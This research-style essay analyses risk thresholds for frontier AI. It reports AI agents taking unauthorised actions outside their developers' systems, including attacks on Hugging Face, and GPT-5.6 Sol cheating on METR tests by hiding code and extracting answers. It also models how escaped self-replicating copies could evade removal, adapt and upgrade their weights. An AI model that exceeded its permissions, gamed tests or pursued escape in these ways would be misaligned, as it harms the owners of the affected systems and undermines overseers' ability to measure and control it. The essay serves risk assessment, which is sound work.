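Running the copies is expensive too. Air and colleagues estimate that renting chips for the larger Qwen model costs $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. At that price, 2,500 copies would have to earn or steal $9 million to $14 million a month. Copies on hacked machines pay no rent, but an owner who finds a stranger using expensive chips has a good reason to investigate.

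Defenders can also improve while the copies stay the same. Suppose removal starts at 0.15 per copy per day, as before, and rises by 0.01 each month as companies learn what to look for. After five months it matches the rate of copying, and the average number of copies peaks at about 43 times its starting level. If removal had stayed at 0.15, the average would have reached about 1,800 times its starting level by then. After ten months the average is back where it started. This is the best argument for bounded harm, because new models keep arriving and defenders can use them. A copy of Opus 4 in early 2026 would have faced defenders with access to Opus 4.6.

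An escaped agent that did its own AI research would struggle to keep up with the leading AI companies. Renting chips to run 2,500 copies of it for a year would cost between $110 million and $170 million, less than half a percent of the $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to computing power for 2026. Since research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running the researchers, the copies would probably fall further behind every month. They could catch up more easily if the leading companies slowed down for safety reasons and the copies didn't.

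### Why the harm might compound

A developer can shut down a model on its own servers with one decision. Air and colleagues argue that once copies are spread over many machines and countries, there is "no single off switch". Anyone trying to remove them would have to find every copy, because one survivor could replicate and rebuild the population. In the birth-and-removal model, removing 90% of 2,500 copies would leave 250, and if birth and removal rates then returned to normal, the population would be back to 2,500 within a few months.

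Slow detection would help the copies. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If half of all copies went unnoticed for that long and companies removed each one as soon as they noticed it, the removal rate would be about 0.07 per copy per day. Each copy would then need to make another only about once every two weeks to keep the number of copies steady. An AI copy may be easier to notice than an ordinary intruder because of the chips it uses, though large data transfers and heavy chip use are routine at companies that run AI models.

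The copies may also adapt, which could save a line of copies that would otherwise die out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* reserves its highest level for agents that can change their own code and strategy, test the changes and keep the ones that work. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.2 new copies per day, but people remove 0.25 per copy per day. A line that starts with one copy makes four more on average before it ends. If each new copy had a 1% chance of finding a way to cut the removal rate for itself and its descendants to 0.15, just under 1% of escapes would lead to a lasting line. An industry with hundreds of escapes would therefore face a considerable risk, even though the risk from each one is small.

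A line of copies also doesn't have to do AI research to improve. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out on its own that it could download the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. An escaped agent could replace its weights with those of a newer open-weight model in the same way, keeping its instructions, memory and money. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A line that kept upgrading would stay roughly that far behind the best models and wouldn't become steadily easier to remove.

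If the escaped agents could also do good research, they might improve the tools they use to find machines, earn money and avoid detection. Improving these tools takes far less computing power than training a new model, so the cost comparison with OpenAI is less reassuring here. Missing both abilities in the same model would therefore be worse than missing each in a different one. But this combination is still hypothetical, since no public test has measured whether escaped copies could improve themselves this way.

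### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

The case for compounding depends on how long copies could spread before anyone noticed. In three incidents in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions outside their developers' systems. None involved self-replication, but they give a rough idea of how long developers take to learn what their agents have done.

Agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on July 20. The company didn't learn until August of a June 18 incident at a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Intrusions involving Google's Gemini models took place in May but were not confirmed until September. Somebody may have suspected the cause earlier, so the time between those dates is an upper limit on how long detection took.

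The table shows how large a line of copies, starting from one copy and with no ceiling, would have grown in the same time at the earlier rates of 0.2 copies made and 0.15 removed.

| Incident | Delay | Average copies, counting lines that died out as zero | Average copies in lines that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | 1.4 to 1.6 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 9 to 40 | 33 to 159 |
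| Gemini intrusions | 93 to 152 days | 105 to 2,000 | 415 to 8,000 |

A delay like the one after the Hugging Face attack would hardly matter, because a surviving line would have only about three copies by the end of it. After a delay as long as the Medicare one, defenders would have to find dozens of copies or more. If there were room for only 10,000 copies, a surviving line would be close to its ceiling of 2,500 after the longest Gemini delay.

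The clean-up would take longer too, though not in proportion to the number of copies. Suppose defenders raised the removal rate to 0.4 per copy per day once they knew about the copies. The number of copies would then decline four times as fast as it had grown, so every four extra days of unnoticed growth would add about one day to the clean-up. This assumes defenders could hunt for thousands of copies as effectively as for three.

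Testers who are looking for unauthorized actions can detect them much sooner. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between July 25 and 28. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings were public by August 5, at most 11 days after the actions.

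Three incidents are too few to give a typical delay, and they may mislead in either direction. A running copy keeps using chips and sending data, which gives defenders more chances to notice it than a single break-in does. But the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out the longest delays.

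## How uncertain measurements of autonomy are near a threshold

METR's time horizon has the best-documented error of any test result, and that error is large for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its test suite were 16 hours or longer. None of the developers' thresholds described so far specifies a number of hours, so the examples below use a hypothetical threshold of 16 hours.

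### From test runs to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's public data, reports that there are typically about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

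According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a model on a small practice set and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, look for cheating, and check that it had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR (2026) fits the success curve given earlier by choosing the horizon h and slope β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. To get the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve to each sample.

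The slope largely determines how well the test can separate two models. METR's corrected estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%, imply a slope (β) of about 0.6. On a curve that shallow, a model with a 20-hour horizon would pass 53% of 16-hour tasks and one with a 12.8-hour horizon would pass 47%. If there are only five tasks of that length, a single task changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points. Results on the tasks nearest the threshold therefore can't distinguish these two models, and the estimate depends heavily on shorter tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

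### What more runs can fix

An agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task. More runs average out this variation, but they do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

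Suppose a test has 12 tasks drawn from a large pool with this pattern, and the model has a 50% chance of passing each mixed task. The standard deviation of the model's overall pass rate is then as follows.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard deviation of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14.4 points |
| 12 | 6 | 12.3 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | 11.8 points |
| 24 | 1 | 10.2 points |

Running 24 tasks once each gives a more precise result than running 12 tasks for ever.

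The data from 26 models show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if all runs were independent and METR's type of curve were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a task would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Their statistical model treats repeated runs as partly redundant. METR's confidence intervals already allow for much of this redundancy, because METR computes them by resampling whole tasks and task families as well as runs.

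Some benchmarks initially report results without repeating runs. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), a test of open-ended scientific discovery, compared four coding agents built on the same underlying model across 40 tasks. The agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no statistically reliable difference between any two. The paper leaves repeated runs to future work, so its results don't show how much an agent's score would vary from run to run.

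Adding tasks seems to narrow the intervals. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours on the larger suite now in use, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The top of the interval was 11 times the bottom and is now about four times, although a later correction to the fitting method may explain part of the change. METR (2026) also reports that when it re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite, the new values generally fell within the old intervals.

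A few tasks can still decide a result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve.

### Weak prompting and tools

A model may fail a task because testers gave it unsuitable tools, worded the instructions badly or stopped it too soon. These mistakes usually make the model look weaker than it is, and repeating the test under the same conditions makes the result more precise without correcting them. METR's practice set helps testers catch obvious problems, but a setup that works on a few practice tasks may not show the model's full ability on the longest tasks.

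The size of the effect is hard to predict. The four agents in *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* used different scaffolds and scored almost the same, so the choice between established scaffolds may not matter much. Tighter limits on attempts and tools may matter more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was built from a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions, but that measure also had only about a year of data from before the others sped up.

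A model could also fail on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating.

### Cheating and the three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

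| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

If the threshold were 16 hours, whether the model crossed it would depend entirely on how cheating was scored. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure if the model could not have solved it. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. More runs wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, since the model would probably cheat on many of those too. Rewording the instructions might help, because METR thinks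 prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. This approach is reasonable if progress is steady. It is least reliable for a model far ahead of the trend, which is also the model a developer most needs to identify.

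Undetected cheating can also bias a score upwards. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If neither step catches the cheating, the run counts as a success.

### The March correction and the choice of curve

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine reported that Opus 4.6's horizon was originally estimated at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is 12 hours.

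In the same note METR shows how much other reasonable choices change the result for Opus 4.6.

| Treatment of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original method | About 14.5 hours |
| March correction | 12 hours |
| Correction, and every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours |
| Correction, and an adjustment for errors in task length | 7.6 hours |
| Correction, and private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
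| Correction, private tasks only, and the task-length adjustment | 5.3 hours |

In the third row, giving the model extra passes lowers its horizon by three hours, which looks impossible but follows from how the curve is fitted. The curve predicts that a strong model will pass almost every short task, so an occasional failure on one flattens the whole curve and moves its 50% crossing to the right. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% further to the left, so the horizon is shorter.

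Task lengths are uncertain because people work at different speeds. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. The size of this effect is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that correcting for it would reduce those horizons by anywhere from zero to 60%.

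METR has published the instructions or solutions for about 15% of its tasks, so a model may have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the answers. METR suspects that the fall to 7.2 hours is mostly due to the model's unusual strength on a few public optimisation tasks.

For recent models, choosing a different curve can lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% but raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. This source of error would therefore be more likely to give a developer a false positive if its threshold used the 50% horizon, and a false negative if it used the 80% horizon.

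Equal changes in the horizon may also reflect unequal changes in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting from two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a fairly small improvement can move a model from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as current ones. If tasks around 16 hours long were also about equally hard, a small improvement could take a model from well below the threshold to well above it, and five tasks would be too few to reveal this.

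METR has since started to address the shortage of long tasks. It added no new models to its chart between May 8 and October 6, according to Metavert, but Kinniment and colleagues updated the chart in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for the strongest models, though open-ended ones are harder to score.

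### A 20-hour model and a 16-hour threshold

The Mythos interval gives a rough idea of how often a test would misclassify a model near the threshold. Suppose errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the measured horizon follows a normal distribution around the logarithm of the true one. A 95% interval spans 2 × 1.96 standard deviations, so

standard deviation = ln(55 / 8.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.48

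About two-thirds of measurements would then be within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. On a log scale, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours is ln(20/16) ≈ 0.22 above the 16-hour threshold, or 0.46 standard deviations, so the chance of measuring it below the threshold is about 32%.

| True horizon | Chance of measuring below 16 hours | Chance of measuring above 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 84% | 16% (false positive) |
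| 12.8 hours | 68% | 32% (false positive) |
| 20 hours | 32% (false negative) | 68% |
| 25 hours | 18% (false negative) | 82% |
| 40 hours | 3% (false negative) | 97% |

The 32% figure is approximate. If the central estimate is 16 hours, the interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, and using only its lower or upper half would give 24% or 36%. The 32% figure also doesn't account for weak tools, undetected cheating or the choice of curve.

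Testing the next model may not catch the mistake. Suppose the developer misses the 20-hour model and then tests a successor with a true horizon of 25 hours. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing both would be about 6%. But the developer would probably use the same tasks, and most of the error comes from the tasks. If both measurements had exactly the same error, the chance of missing both would be 18%. METR notes that errors are correlated across models, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual horizon estimates. The correlation also makes a second test less useful as a check on the first.

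Noise of this size does not matter when a model is far from the threshold. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so even the top of the range was under six hours.

### When noise is a reason for caution

In the table, a 12.8-hour model produces a false positive exactly as often as a 20-hour model produces a false negative, so noise in the tests alone gives developers no reason to err on the side of caution.

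This changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a test gives 12 hours, and the developer has no other information about the model. With a standard deviation of 0.48, there is about a 27% chance that the true horizon is above the 16-hour threshold. If both mistakes are equally bad, the break-even probability is 50%, and the developer should treat the model as below the threshold. If a false negative is four times as bad, the break-even probability is 20%, and the developer should treat the model as above it. With a more precise test, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance would be only 0.2%, and the developer could treat the model as below the threshold in both cases. Noise therefore calls for more caution here only because a false negative is worse. If a false positive were four times as bad instead, a standard deviation of 0.48 would be a reason to wait before treating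 the model as above the threshold, even after a measurement of 20 hours.

A consistent bias also changes the error rates. If weak tools made every measurement 30% too low, the test would miss the 20-hour model 61% of the time instead of 32%. If errors in task length made every measurement 30% too high, the test would miss that model only 16% of the time but would put the 12.8-hour model over the threshold 53% of the time. A developer could correct for a bias of known size, but it usually knows at most the likely direction.

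Some evidence suggests that tests understate ability. Poor tools, deliberate underperformance and counting cheating as failure all lower a model's score. Counting cheating as failure could have a very large effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, since discarding the cheating runs raised its estimate more than sixfold. METR's method of measuring human times may also lead tests to understate ability, because it ignores failed human attempts. METR acknowledges that treating these attempts as evidence of a longer task would raise the task lengths.

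There is also substantial evidence that tests overstate practical ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and the people it times usually know less about the project than an employee would, so they take longer. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exceed the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the human testers are a very small and biased sample.

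These two groups of errors partly concern different questions. Cheating and weak tools make it harder to tell whether a model can do the tasks in the test, while the messiness of real work makes it harder to tell whether a model that passes can replicate itself or replace a researcher. A false negative is more likely if a developer measures a heavily cheating model by METR's usual rule, and a false positive is more likely if the developer treats a long time horizon on software tasks as proof of research ability. No published evidence shows which effect is larger, so a developer can't assume that its tests underestimate a model's abilities.

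This difficulty has already arisen with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's work enough to make two years of progress in one. METR estimates that the pace of progress has nearly doubled, but the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. Its attribution of about 80% of the acceleration to AI is also very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the estimate could be too high because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, or because progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. METR also thought it could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

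## Internal productivity data and how late they show acceleration

Models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by early 2026. Scores below certain cutoffs let the company rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model roughly reached those cutoffs. The company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold.

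An AI company can study its own work instead of relying on benchmarks. It knows how much of its code AI wrote, how much staff delegate to AI, and how good each new model is, including models it never releases. These records show more directly than any benchmark whether AI is speeding up research, but some of them change only after it has been doing so for months.

### From early indicators to late ones

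When AI gets better at research, the measures in a company's records change in a rough order. Success on set tasks rises first, because staff can test a model as soon as it exists. If the model does well, they give it more of their work, and after a few weeks they can estimate how much faster they work with it. Output such as finished code increases next. The rate at which new models improve changes last, because the company has to train and score several models with AI's help before a new trend is visible.

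Anthropic's figures for 2026 cover all five.

| Indicator, from early to late | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Success on set tasks | Most autonomy tests saturated (February) | Best task-based tests saturated (August) |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| Speed-up that staff report for themselves | About 6 times (with Claude Mythos 5) | About 12 times (October) |
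| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter) | Over 45 times (third quarter) |
| Pace of model improvement, compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.7 times (Claude Haiku 5.5 system card) | 1.9 times (November) |

Of these measures, the pace of improvement is the closest to Anthropic's threshold, and it has changed far less than the others. A change in pace also takes time to detect. Suppose a company's models usually gain 15 points a year on some index and the pace then doubles. After two months, its newest model would be only 2.5 points above the old trend, and one unusually good or bad model could create or hide a gap of that size.

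Anthropic's automation index, published on September 17, estimates the share of research that Claude leads under human supervision. The company used its own models to make the ratings. Even an accurate share would be hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the staff's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work would take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. But staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and the index leaves out much of that assistance.

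The code figures have the opposite weakness, because they rise much faster than research does. Anthropic's amended share-offering document, quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), reports that engineers added on average over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of September's contributions. A few people running many agents could account for part of the jump from the previous quarter's eightfold figure, because that figure describes a typical engineer and the new one is an average.

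In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that eight times as much code implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, a personal view that some colleagues reject. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else researchers do held fixed. Eight times as much code then doubles output. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. With 45 times as much code of the old quality, output would rise by a factor of about 3.6, roughly double the acceleration that anyone has measured in Anthropic's models.

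### METR's randomised trials

Self-reports of productivity proved unreliable in a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

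The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown can't be used to predict the effect of current models. But even after doing the work, the developers believed the tools had sped them up, and better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging their own speed.

METR tried to repeat the trial. In a statement quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, it called the new data unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part in a study that would make them do some tasks without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 10% of their time and the other half 50%. The true average saving is 30%, but if everyone in the second group declines, the trial will measure only 10%.

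This bias grows as AI becomes more useful, so a trial of this kind is more likely to miss a speed-up when it is large. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure time per task for developers who ran several agents at once.

Without a reliable trial, most evidence on individual productivity comes from asking people. According to a LessWrong post by wunan, an earlier Anthropic system card gave a median speed-up of two times among heavy users and a mean of over three, so a few people must have reported very large gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the later fourfold figure for Mythos Preview and recommends that an outside party interview staff and managers. It favours responses from employees who understand exactly what each kind of speed-up means over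 a representative sample.

The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers came partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

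A twelvefold productivity gain for individuals and a pace of 1.9 times for the company could both be true. In the earlier example, where labour and computing power replace each other poorly (σ = 0.5, equal weights), 12 times as much research labour multiplies output by only 1.85. The example's numbers are invented, so the close match with 1.9 is a coincidence, and staff may instead have exaggerated their gains. If computing power is the bottleneck, further productivity gains will add little, but if staff exaggerated, real gains could still speed up research a good deal.

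### A survey with one box for everything under 50%

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The company's February Risk Report stated that none of them believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what happened before that result.

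Five of the 16 first chose an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a negative. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

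Following up only with people who gave high answers can correct answers that were too high, but not answers that were too low. METR considered this a minor problem because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

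METR's more serious objection was that the lowest answer option was "under 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. If a false negative is nine times as harmful as a false positive, a developer should act on any probability above 10%. Fifteen answers of "under 50%" can't show whether the probability is above 10%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

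Better options would still have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that research could speed up dramatically before AI fully replaces any researcher. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. An employee could therefore correctly answer that Opus 4.6 could not replace a colleague, even if the company's progress was accelerating. Opinions about replacement also depended on the software around the model. Some respondents thought that, with powerful enough software, Opus 4.6 would already qualify as a replacement, and in one of Anthropic's automated tests an experimental setup more than doubled the standard setup's performance.

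METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use. It also drew on private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the published evidence.

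Anthropic's finding was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it didn't exist when the company made it. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR published its review on May 8. A developer can't wait for the public's experience with a model before deciding how to use it internally, and there is no such experience if the model never leaves the company. METR recommended tracking earlier signals, such as algorithmic efficiency and the company's spending on each input to research.

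### What Anthropic and METR reported, February to November 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to fully automate research. Anthropic also hoped for new ways to assess research ability, since existing assessments were saturating.

The next Risk Report, published on August 14, rated the same risk "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as no change, although February's rating was one step lower. It also notes that the company had become less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August report acknowledged that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

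In mid-September, the automation index showed Claude leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, still reported no sustained doubling of the pace. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Haiku 5.5 card raised the estimate to 1.7.

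On November 2 Anthropic amended its share-offering document. According to Infobae, which quotes the document in Spanish, the company expected that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, based on future models rather than current ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the document, adds that Anthropic had not found any current model to be over the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic also told investors that it had not always recognised significant accelerations promptly and might fail to do so again.

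METR published its assessment three days later. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included unreleased Anthropic models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important stages of training.

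According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

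METR's *Updates* lists a second document from November 5, a review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research. METR read both the public report and a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### Did Anthropic miss its threshold?

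Anthropic's threshold requires AI to speed up the company's work enough for it to make two years of progress in one. METR's figure of 1.9 is slightly below that doubling, and it covers acceleration from every cause. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At the same share, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace.

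Assume that METR's confidence interval describes a lognormal distribution centred on 1.9. If AI caused all of the acceleration, Anthropic had crossed the threshold if the total pace had at least doubled, which has a probability of about 37%. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the total pace must have reached 2.25 times the earlier pace, which has a probability of about 14%. If a false negative is nine times as harmful as a false positive, Anthropic should act as though it had crossed the threshold in either case, because both probabilities are above the break-even point of 10%. If a false negative is only four times as harmful, the break-even point is 20%, and the decision depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is one of METR's least certain estimates.

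The 1.9 figure also depends on an uncertain baseline. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, as METR thought possible, and a normal pace would have been 25% faster, the measured acceleration would fall to about 1.5 times. But METR also noted that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates had recently increased again.

Anthropic training a much larger model could also reasonably explain the early part of the jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found this more plausible than AI having made the company's researchers three times as fast. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A larger model brings a gain forward once but doesn't keep raising the pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit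 this account, with one step at Mythos and little other change in the trend. The scores of the unreleased models fit it much less well, because progress continued at the faster pace after Mythos.

These doubts support the view that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold, at least with the models it had released. The finding on Opus 5.5 covered only that model, while METR's estimate also used unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October. So Opus 5.5 could have been below the threshold even if the company as a whole was close to it or past it.

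Ajeya Cotra of METR disagrees. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its formal review of the August report, METR was more cautious and called it only plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted some of the information that could settle the disagreement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

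The evidence for late recognition is stronger than the evidence for a missed threshold. METR judged that the August report understated an acceleration already under way, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had been slow to recognise earlier accelerations. Each new published estimate of the pace was higher than the last. Part of that rise may be real acceleration between September and November, but Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included newer, unreleased models. A public estimate that leaves those models out describes the company as it was several months earlier.

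Outsiders also expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR explains in its summary that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and depends on growing computing power. People who expect little acceleration reasonably want more evidence before they accept that the pace has changed, and waiting for it adds to the delay.

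How late Anthropic was depends on when it crossed the threshold, if it did. If the threshold requires a full year in which the company makes two years of progress, and the faster pace began in October 2025, Anthropic could not have met it before October 2026. On November 2 it was still telling investors that it might meet the threshold soon, so any delay by then had lasted only weeks. If the threshold is met as soon as the pace doubles, and the models of July 15 had already doubled it, the delay had reached nearly four months by early November. In the earlier example with harm doubling every four months, a four-month delay would cause 5.8 units of harm instead of 4.

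## What epidemic surveillance shows about detecting growth late

Anthropic's public estimates of its own pace lagged its newest models by several months. Health agencies face a similar lag, because an infection reaches their records only after a series of delays. Researchers measured those delays during the COVID-19 pandemic and estimated how much harm acting late caused.

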